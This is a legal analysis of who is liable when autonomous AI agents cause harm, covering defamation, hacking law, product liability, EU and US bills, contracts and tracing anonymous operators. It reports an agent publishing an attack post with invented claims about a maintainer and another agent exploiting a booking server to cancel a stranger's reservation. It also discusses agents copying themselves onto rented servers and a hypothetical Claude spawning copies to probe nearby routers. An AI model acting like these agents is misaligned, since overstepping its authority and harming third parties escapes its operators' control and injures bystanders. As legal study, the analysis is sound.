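The title of MJ Rathbun's post names Shambaugh, so its subject is clear. It is harder to tell whether the post states facts. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a writer cannot escape liability just by adding "in my opinion", because an opinion may imply a false fact. For example, "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" suggests that the speaker knows of a lie. But insults and exaggerations that nobody would take literally are not statements of fact. Nor is a judgement if the writer gives the true facts behind it, so that readers can assess it for themselves.

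Much of the post is probably on the safe side of this line. A court can't test whether someone is protecting a "little fiefdom", and calling him insecure is a guess about his state of mind. The accusation of prejudice is closer to the line, although American courts often treat such charges as opinion when the writer explains the reasons for them. Shambaugh's strongest claim would rest on the details the agent invented and presented as fact. He would have to show that each one was both false and damaging. An invented history of treating contributors unfairly might meet that test, but a false figure for the speed of some code would not.

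The operator could argue that nobody believes what an AI writes. A similar argument helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist, the only person who read the claim, had not believed it. MJ Rathbun wrote for the public, and the online comments that took its side suggest that some readers believed it.

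Those comments would also help to prove harm, though Shambaugh's own description of the attack as "ineffectual" would not. This matters particularly in England, where since 2013 a claimant has had to show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

### Fault when nobody read the post

The fault an American defamation claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures, including people prominent only in a particular controversy. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court allowed states to require less of private individuals, but not to impose liability without fault. Most states require them to prove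 negligence.

Shambaugh would argue that he was a private figure. Closing a code proposal was a routine volunteer task, and he became well known only because of the attack. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. The operator would reply that matplotlib is important software and that its maintainers had taken a public position on AI contributions. Shambaugh's argument seems better, unless he had campaigned on the issue before February 2026.

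If Shambaugh is a private figure, he must show that the operator was careless about whether the agent's posts were true, which is fairly easy to argue when nobody checked them. If the post concerned a matter of public interest, he would also have to prove actual harm to recover damages under *Gertz*, unless he could prove actual malice. Actual harm can include humiliation and distress.

Actual malice would be very hard to prove. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a defendant is reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, and failing to investigate is not enough. An operator who never read the post could not have doubted anything in it. The rule was meant to protect speakers who make honest mistakes, but here it would also protect an operator who chose not to look. A claimant can sometimes still establish actual malice by proving that the defendant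 deliberately avoided the truth, and the operator's message "you respond, dont ask me" may be evidence of that. But the operator sent such messages about other people's comments, and they may show laziness rather than fear of what the agent would say.

The agent's state of mind can't substitute for the operator's unless the law attributes it to the operator. The objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI programs would avoid this problem in ordinary cases. But the constitutional rule on actual malice binds both judges and legislatures, so it is doubtful that they could apply the standard to public figures' claims.

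### Did the operator publish it?

The operator says they did not see the post until it was online. Under the older American Restatement on defamation, a person can publish a statement intentionally or by a negligent act, such as leaving a libellous letter where others are likely to read it. Setting up an agent with a blog and telling it to write frequently goes further. Like a newspaper owner who is asleep when the paper goes to press, the operator wanted posts to appear and left only their content to the agent.

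An Australian case supports this view. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court held that media companies had published the comments readers left on their Facebook pages, even though they had neither written nor read them. The court reasoned that the companies had taken part in communicating the comments by creating the pages and inviting readers to comment. Several Australian states have since given online hosts new defences, but the court's reasoning about what counts as publication would apply to an operator who sets up a blog.

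The strongest precedent for the operator is an English decision from 2009. The judge held that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results, because software produced them without human input and Google had only helped people find what others had written. That reasoning is less persuasive for MJ Rathbun, because the agent wrote the attack on Shambaugh rather than extracting it from something already written.

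The operator might also be liable for leaving the post online. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of a tavern's toilet. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, but it was still there that evening. A California court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owner had republished the message. MJ Rathbun's operator likewise left the post up after hearing of the angry reaction. But this argument treats the post as somebody else's writing, and an American statute usually protects people from liability for what others write online.

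### Can Section 230 protect the operator?

The statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by another "information content provider". In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) describes it as a compromise between the older roles of a phone company, which carries what callers say and isn't liable for it, and a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them. Section 230 let internet companies host other people's words without a newspaper's liability.

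GitHub is plainly such a host. The operator's argument would be less obvious, but it has some textual support because the section protects users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the section to a private individual who had posted another person's defamatory article to internet discussion groups. MJ Rathbun's operator could similarly claim to be a user who only passed on text a model generated.

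The operator is protected only if another information content provider supplied the post, and it is hard to identify one. Such a provider must be a person or entity, and the law treats software as neither. The operator could name the model developer, but the definition covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so an operator who is also partly responsible loses the protection.

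*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) suggests how a court might decide. A website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court denied the site protection for those answers because it had helped create the allegedly unlawful content, but protected it for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" and told the agent to push back against bullies is more like the website in its role of writing the compulsory questions. An operator who asked only for bug fixes would have a stronger claim to have contributed nothing to the libel, but would still need to identify someone else who had written it.

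Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Like Ayres and Balkin, he argues that a company should gain no legal advantage by replacing its human writers with software. Hobbyists seldom replace anyone, but if Section 230 protected the operator, the law would treat nobody as the post's author, and Shambaugh could not sue anyone for it.

### Google's AI summaries in Munich

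Courts in Germany have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems write. In LG München I (2026), a regional court considered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. A publishing house and a subsidiary complained that searches combining a company name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary linking them to subscription traps and name changes meant to hide their identity. They said the system had mixed them up with unrelated businesses.

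Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, and was therefore liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. German law has long treated ordinary search engines this way. On 28 May 2026 the court rejected the argument and banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The written judgment gives three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026): the summaries are newly worded, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would have no remedy if courts treated them as search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, adds that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also rejected the idea that readers should check the answers themselves. Courts in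 Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. Google said it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

All three reasons in the written judgment fit the Rathbun post. Vetrugno's emphasis on control fits less well, because the operator did not build any of the models and could not change how they worked. Google also presents its summaries as part of its own service, whereas the attack appeared under the agent's name and readers did not know who was behind it. A German court might still hold the operator directly responsible for setting up the blog and telling the agent to fill it. If not, it could treat the operator like an ordinary search engine, which is liable if it fails to act after a clear complaint.

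Whether a claimant must prove fault also depends on the remedy. The publishers won an interim order to stop the claims, and German law grants such orders without proof of fault. To get damages, Shambaugh would normally have to prove that the operator was at least careless.

### Hacking laws and intent

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, sets out its main offences. These include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and either obtaining information from it or recklessly causing damage. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may also be able to sue, though usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, which is more than the price of a pilates class.

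If the gym had been in Chicago, Bird could first dispute that the access was unauthorised. Recent precedent has narrowed the CFAA, as PYMNTS notes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described the question as whether a gate to part of a computer system is up or down. A server that lets anyone cancel anyone's reservation looks like an open gate. A prosecutor would reply that a customer's login gives access only to that customer's own bookings, even if the server fails to block access to others.

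Intent would be the larger obstacle. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but a rogue agent may just be pursuing its assigned goal in a way that exceeds its authority. Cohen and colleagues report that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

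They find guidance in two older cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage in a car. Both cases help a prosecutor against someone who did not want the damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update, whereas Bird wanted a place in a class and his agent chose to exploit the server.

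The recklessness offence doesn't remove this difficulty, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company takes a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws and leaves it with a route to the internet. A hobbyist who points such a model at strangers' servers takes the same risk and also intends the access. For Bird, the answer would depend on what he did after the agent reported that it could book beyond the normal limit. If he then ordered it to move him up the waitlist, knowing that it would exploit the server again, a jury could find that he intended the access and used the agent as his tool. The jury probably could not find this if he only asked whether a move was possible.

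Australia's federal Criminal Code leads to a similar result. Under section 478.1, a person commits an offence by intentionally causing access to restricted data, or modification of it, that they know is unauthorised. Data is restricted only if an access control system protects it, so the missing check on cancellations could matter here too. Section 477.2 covers modifications that impair data. The person need only be reckless about the impairment, but must still know that the modification is unauthorised.

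Cancelling the stranger's reservation modified data that Bird had no right to modify. Using an agent would not excuse him, because under section 476.2 a person causes a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it. A prosecutor would still have to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, what he knew and intended before the agent acted. Reports of his request conflict, which might make only a modest difference in negligence but could therefore decide a criminal case. A conviction would not automatically compensate the person who lost the place, although an Australian court can order an offender to make good a loss.

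### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes this from a Bloomberg report, Eastland's (2026) *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Eastland also found few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that designs a model and the person who uses it.

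The warning is about right for the gym incident, because there may be no guilty mind, as hacking law requires, and no loss of a kind that negligence law compensates. It would be too pessimistic if an agent physically damaged someone's equipment, because a careless operator could be liable whatever they intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with AI, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ohm was less confident about criminal law, because some offences require an intent that only humans have.

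The day after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

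Some coverage mentions only developers, but Hawley's press release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, names "AI agent operators and developers". None of these accounts mentions an exemption for private individuals, so the bill appears to cover hobbyists. The accounts differ on what makes an operator liable. Roll Call says Hawley's plan would make users liable for "reckless deployment", while 葉 says it requires knowledge. A jury might well find that someone like Bird was reckless to keep using an agent that had just reported getting round a booking limit, but it would be much harder to prove he knew the agent would cause damage.

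The reports also disagree about the bill's progress. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Neither reports a vote. Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

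Ohm suggested letting people harmed by an agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer under the CFAA. If Congress also lowered the $5,000 threshold, that might help more than another criminal offence. Neither proposal would help Shambaugh, because the blog post about him didn't involve hacking.

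## What share falls on the model developer, the software author and the platform?

Animal law seldom has to look beyond the keeper because a dog has no manufacturer, but an AI agent has several makers. Anthropic trained the model behind Andrew Bird's agent, Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw, and the agent did its damage through a booking system that apparently lacked a basic check. A victim can sue anyone who broke a duty of their own, or several such people or companies together. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell those models to do.

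### Is an agent a product?

American courts distinguish three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item differ from its design, such as a loose wire in a kettle. A design defect makes every item more dangerous than it needed to be. A warning defect is the maker's failure to tell users about a risk they could not see for themselves. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a claim over an agent would usually concern its design. The person who lost the gym place might argue that OpenClaw should always ask its operator before changing somebody else's booking.

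Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have hesitated to apply them to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that it might cover software that fails to do its job. More recently, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a claim proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product, and the claim concerned its design rather than what it expressed.

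That distinction favours the gym member, whom the agent harmed by sending a cancellation. Shambaugh's complaint is about words, so he would have to reframe it as one about design, perhaps that the software let an agent publish without approval. Neither claim would have much chance in an American court, because product liability there generally compensates only injury and property damage. Australia's consumer statute expressly counts computer software as goods, but a manufacturer's liability for unsafe goods doesn't cover a cancelled pilates booking either.

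Victims with a qualifying loss may find fault easier to prove than they expect. Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to see inside an AI system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for a self-hosted agent, because a cancelled booking could result from the operator's instructions as easily as from a flaw in the model.

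### A careless operator and a defective product

A victim may be able to prove both that the operator was careless and that the software was defective. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may then collect the whole award from any one defendant. Under *comparative fault*, the court assigns each party, including the victim, a percentage of the blame. *Contribution* lets a defendant who pays more than their share recover the excess from the others.

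Courts have long weighed one party's carelessness against another's defective product. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping trolley broke and injured a customer. The jury put 80% of the fault on the supermarket and 20% on the trolley's manufacturer, which was strictly liable. California's Supreme Court held that the two companies should split the loss in those proportions.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to cut the electricity bill for a shared site, and the agent turns off the heating in a neighbouring greenhouse. Frost kills plants worth $40,000. The company that sold the agent software had promised that the agent would ask before touching other people's equipment, but a bug made it skip the question. The operator had given the agent an administrator's password it did not need, and the grower had switched off a frost alarm. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the operator,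 30% to the company and 10% to the grower.

The grower can therefore recover 90% of the loss, or $36,000. The operator owes $24,000 of that and the company owes $12,000. If the grower collects the full $36,000 from the company, the company can claim $24,000 from the operator. The choice of rule matters when the operator has only $4,000.

| Situation | Operator pays | Company pays | Grower receives |
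|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay in full | $24,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Operator has $4,000, joint and several liability | $4,000 | $32,000 | $36,000 |
| Operator has $4,000, each pays only their own share | $4,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Operator has $4,000, the others divide the missing $20,000 by fault | $4,000 | $27,000 | $31,000 |

These rules vary by place. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, but not for pain and distress. In Victoria, where the gym incident happened, each careless defendant normally pays only their own share of a financial loss or property damage. To be sure of collecting everything, the gym member would therefore have to sue Bird, Anthropic, Steinberger and the booking software's maker, which would be far out of proportion to a dispute over one class.

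Shambaugh does not know which model wrote the post, so he could not choose a developer to sue. Some American states let a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to somebody who is not in court. If each party pays only its own share, any fault the jury assigns to an absent developer reduces what the operator owes. But the operator would have to identify the model and prove that its developer was at fault.

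### A hobbyist under European Union law

The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. According to Axios, the directive makes it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The word "commercial" matters a great deal to hobbyists. Suppose someone in Cologne sets up OpenClaw in 2027, connects it to a new paid model from OpenAI, and the agent harms a stranger.

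The stranger must first identify a manufacturer. The directive covers software both on the user's own computer and in the cloud, so OpenAI is the manufacturer of the model. The directive probably doesn't apply to OpenClaw's author, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company built OpenClaw into a product it sold, that company would be responsible for OpenClaw. Models that companies give away are harder to classify, because a company may publish one to attract paying customers.

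A hobbyist who runs an agent at home and never sells it is outside the directive. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, so it could also cover the hobbyist, but a manufacturer is liable only if the product reached the market or went into service in the course of a commercial activity.

Next, the stranger must have suffered a loss the directive covers: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely financial or reputational harm. So someone in Shambaugh's position in Europe would have no claim under it unless the attack had made him ill. A European gym member might argue that the agent had destroyed data by deleting the reservation, but that record belonged to the gym's business.

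If the agent had instead wiped a stranger's family photographs, the claim against OpenAI could go ahead. The stranger would have to show that the model was less safe than people may reasonably expect. A court must presume a defect if OpenAI defies an order to hand over evidence. It must also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the stranger shows that a defect is likely. The hobbyist's carelessness would not reduce what OpenAI owed the stranger. OpenAI would have to recover the hobbyist's share separately.

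The EU's AI Act adds little to a case against a hobbyist. It places duties on "deployers" of AI systems, but excludes from that term anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, such as booking an exercise class. An unpaid "social experiment" would probably also count as personal. The Act also relies on regulators rather than claims for damages. According to Axios, regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content, but the more important rules on high-risk systems are still to come.

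A third measure, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims sue hobbyists. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. For personal users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or if they were required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so. Someone who rewrote an agent's standing instructions to make it more combative might well have met the first condition. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

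Claims against the hobbyist are left to national law. In Germany, the stranger would normally have to prove that the hobbyist was careless and harmed a protected interest, such as health, property or the general right of personality. In France, article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people strictly liable for things in their keeping, but lawyers disagree about whether software without a physical form is a "thing". If French courts decided that it was, a hobbyist in Lyon could have to pay for an accident that a hobbyist in Cologne would not have to pay for. National law also governs defamation.

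### Bills before the US Congress

The most detailed federal proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, has no personal-use exemption for American hobbyists. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and count financial and reputational injury as harm, so Shambaugh's and the gym member's losses would at least fit its definition of harm.

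A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. It would also be strictly liable if a defect made the system unreasonably dangerous. To prove that the design was defective, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

Under the bill, a hobbyist would be a "deployer", a term that includes people who use an AI system for themselves. Deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. OpenClaw invites its users to edit SOUL.md, so the combative lines that MJ Rathbun's operator added were probably not a substantial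 modification. Retraining a downloaded model so that it never refuses a request probably would be.

Under these rules, a court would have to dismiss an operator who used an agent roughly as its makers intended, provided the developer was in court and could pay. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. A hobbyist in Ohio who ran a free model from a foreign laboratory could therefore have to pay for that laboratory's mistakes. The bill would reduce this risk, but not remove it, by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States.

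The bill also leaves unclear how it would treat people who build their own agents. A "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, owns or substantially modifies a system for personal use, which could describe someone who assembles an agent from free parts. The definition does not exclude volunteers, so OpenClaw's author would be a developer under the bill, though not under the European directive. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. If a court dismissed a careless operator from the federal claim, the operator might still face an ordinary negligence claim under state law, though lawyers would argue about whether that claim conflicted with the bill.

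The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Shambaugh could therefore use it if Congress passed it in time. Congress has not passed it, and the bill will lapse if it is still unpassed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

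Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is at an earlier stage. She announced it as a discussion draft, seeking comments before introducing a bill, in a press release of 7 October 2026 carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Someone like the gym member would then not have to prove that Anthropic was careless. The coverage is mostly about developers, with little on users. If the final text left state law alone, a victim could still sue a careless operator as well.

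Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This duty is closer to ordinary negligence law.

The bill most directly about personal agents is S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. It would require large online platforms to let people's authorised agents shop, post and manage accounts for them on the same terms as a human user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers should divide the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of an agent that is told to "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses a much more expensive one than the user expected.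 The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

S. 5051 is also written for agents that people get from a provider, which would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep auditable records. An OpenClaw user has no such provider. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would have to act in the user's best interest. That duty would do more to protect Bird than to protect the stranger on the waitlist, whose place the agent took because it was pursuing Bird's interest. Davis Wright Tremaine says the duties also include avoiding foreseeable harm, but that would help the stranger only if it covers harm to people other than the user.

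### What the contracts say

While legislatures deliberate, companies have used contracts to allocate responsibility among their own customers. GitHub's terms of service forbid bots to register accounts but allow a "machine account", which a human must set up by accepting the terms and giving a valid email address. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". So between GitHub and MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator had accepted responsibility for whatever the agent did on the site.

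Model developers have similar terms. In its terms for individuals, OpenAI makes users responsible for both their input and the model's output, and tells them to check the output before sharing it. It also caps its liability to most users at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is more. Anyone who runs Meta's Llama 3.3, one of OpenClaw's default models, accepts a licence that requires them to reimburse Meta if a third party sues over their use of the model. OpenClaw's own open-source licence disclaims all liability.

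None of this binds a stranger, because a contract can take away only the rights of people who agreed to it. If a homeowner promises a ladder's manufacturer never to sue, a passer-by hit by the ladder can still sue. Shambaugh never agreed with Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI to accept the risk of MJ Rathbun's posts. If he had a good claim against one of them, the developer could not use its contract with the operator as a defense. It could pay Shambaugh and then demand the money under the operator's promise to reimburse it, but it could collect no more than the operator owns.

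A victim may also have agreed to the platform's terms, however. Shambaugh uses GitHub, and its terms ask users to release the company from claims arising from disputes with other users. Even without that clause, Section 230 would probably protect GitHub as the host of the post. The operator's promise to GitHub does not give Shambaugh a claim either, since he was not a party to it. At most, it is evidence that the operator knew a human had to answer for the account.

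The gym member's contract is much more useful. The gym accepted a reservation and then let a stranger's software cancel it. A claim for breach of contract avoids the rule against compensating purely financial loss, and Australian consumer law also requires businesses to provide services with due care. The member might get a refund or a free class, and the gym could pursue its software supplier for the missing check. Bird might still be liable for exploiting the missing check, just as a burglar is liable even if the window was open, but for a small loss the gym is by far the easiest party to sue.

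Some legislators want to restrict these contracts. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waived a claimant's rights or unreasonably limited liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would cancel contracts that shift leading developers' liability onto other businesses. As described, that provision would not help a private individual, such as a hobbyist, who accepts the same terms. The EU directive goes further by barring manufacturers from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

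### Who should bear the loss?

The best argument for placing responsibility on developers is that fixing a model can prevent the same accident in every agent that uses the new version, while an operator who learns from a mistake improves only one agent. Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said much the same while opposing new regulation.

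Developers who run their models on their own servers can also pass the cost on to users. If agents cause $1 million of harm for every billion requests, a developer can charge a tenth of a cent more for each. Heavy users then pay more than occasional ones. But a careful user pays the same price per request as a careless one, unless the developer can tell them apart. A company that gives its model away has no price to raise and might stop publishing models.

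*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes sorting agents into five levels of autonomy and moving liability from users towards developers as users have less control. The proposal is modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to those who made it self-driving. Yao's transfer of liability from users to developers or deployers rests on a similar idea.

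The comparison works well for an agent that a company sells as a finished service. It fits a hobbyist's agent less well, because a British car counts as self-driving only after the government has authorised it, and its owner did not assemble it from downloaded parts. MJ Rathbun's operator deliberately increased the agent's autonomy by scheduling nearly everything and telling it not to ask. If low control alone moved liability to the developer, operators could reduce theirs by supervising less. Interface partly avoids this problem by counting the "integrators" who enable an agent's advanced abilities among those responsible, and for a self-hosted agent the integrator is largely the operator.

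The main argument for placing the loss on operators is that they set the agent's permissions, which a developer cannot change on someone else's computer, and get whatever benefit the agent brings. Making free software's authors pay for every misuse would also put the loss on volunteers, and could affect people like Shambaugh, who give away code that millions of others build on.

Some proposals would protect developers more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a carrot that a government could offer developers in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. An audit might make a model safer, but if the model still caused harm, immunity would leave the victim with only the operator to sue. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead make leading developers strictly liable, but only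 for catastrophic harm, which would exclude a libellous blog post or a lost gym place.

It seems fairest to divide the loss by what each party could have changed. If an agent does harm because it had a password it did not need, or because nobody read its posts, the operator should bear most of the loss. If a paid model ignores a clear instruction to ask first, the developer should bear most of it, since the operator had already taken the obvious precaution. On the public evidence, both incidents look more like the first case, although Anthropic might owe a share in the Melbourne case if its model was unusually prone to exploiting flaws. The current law does not reliably divide losses this way, at least for developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, wrote on 2 December that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

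## What if the operator cannot be found or cannot pay?

Even if the law is on Scott Shambaugh's side, he could collect nothing, because he has no named person to sue. When The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* appeared, the agent, MJ Rathbun, was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it. Its operator later came forward but gave no name. Other victims will find an operator who cannot pay, such as a student with no savings. People bitten by dogs can face both problems too, but many places reduce them with tags, microchips and insurance.

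### Tracing an anonymous operator

A victim who knows only an account name can ask a court to make companies reveal who is behind it. In the United States, the victim sues "John Doe" and asks for permission to send the companies a subpoena, a binding demand for records. Judges do not grant permission automatically, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey decision that many courts follow, the claimant must try to notify the anonymous person, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. Shambaugh would therefore need evidence that particular details in the post were false before he could use a subpoena to identify the operator.

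English courts can order anyone who became mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to help identify the wrongdoer. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 case in which customs officials had to name the importers of a chemical that infringed a patent. Australia has a similar procedure. In 2020 a Melbourne dentist got the Federal Court's permission to pursue Google in the United States for records that might identify the author of an anonymous bad review.

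A search for MJ Rathbun's operator would start with GitHub, which should have the account's email address and the internet addresses it connected from. The email provider may have a recovery phone number. An internet address would identify a broadband company or the host of a rented server, and either probably has the customer's name and payment card. A model developer may also have billing details, and perhaps the text of recent requests. If one of those requests contained a draft of the attack, it would connect a paying customer to the post.

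Each step may need a separate court order. Meanwhile, companies routinely delete old logs and the time limit for suing runs out. In California and England, a claimant normally has only one year to sue for defamation. The gym member would have had fewer steps to trace, because the cancellation probably came through Andrew Bird's own login, but paying a lawyer to write a first letter would have cost more than the class.

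An operator who plans ahead can become hard to trace in several ways. Running the model on their own computer leaves no records with a developer. MJ Rathbun's operator had a similar advantage from switching between providers, because Shambaugh would not know which of them to ask. GitHub requires the human behind a machine account to give a valid email address, but a throwaway address is valid as long as somebody can read the mail. Software can hide the operator's internet address, a prepaid card can hide who paid, and a foreign host may ignore a court order. Still, an agent that runs for weeks gives its operator many chances to make a revealing mistake. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator without any court order.

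A chain of agents can also make it hard to trace which agent did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on another company's model, and brings in small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the Claude agent that approved the connection.

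In this story the FBI finds the user easily, but nobody can tell whether the user's own agents made the mistake or somebody else's agent misled them. That hardly matters if every sub-agent runs inside one person's OpenClaw installation, since the same operator answers for all of them, but it matters a great deal when an agent gets help from agents that strangers run. Arbel and colleagues add that even well-meaning users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks being sued.

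### Agents left running

An operator who loses interest may stop reading the agent's messages, but the agent still runs on schedule and keeps posting or booking. If the English rule on abandoned animals applied, the operator would remain the keeper until somebody else became one.

Someone else could become the agent's keeper in several ways. A person who buys a second-hand computer, finds an agent on it and lets it run would be the new keeper. A hacker who takes control of an agent is like a dog thief, who becomes a keeper without releasing the owner from liability. The company hosting an unpaid server is a harder case, since it can switch the agent off but has no use for it. If it keeps the server on for a few weeks while trying to collect payment, it resembles someone who takes in a stray to return it, and should not become the keeper.

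If an agent rents a server and starts a copy of itself, its operator should answer for the copy, by the same reasoning that the owner of a cow normally owns its calf. An operator who publishes the agent's settings for others to use is more like a breeder selling puppies, because each new operator decides whether to run an agent with those settings.

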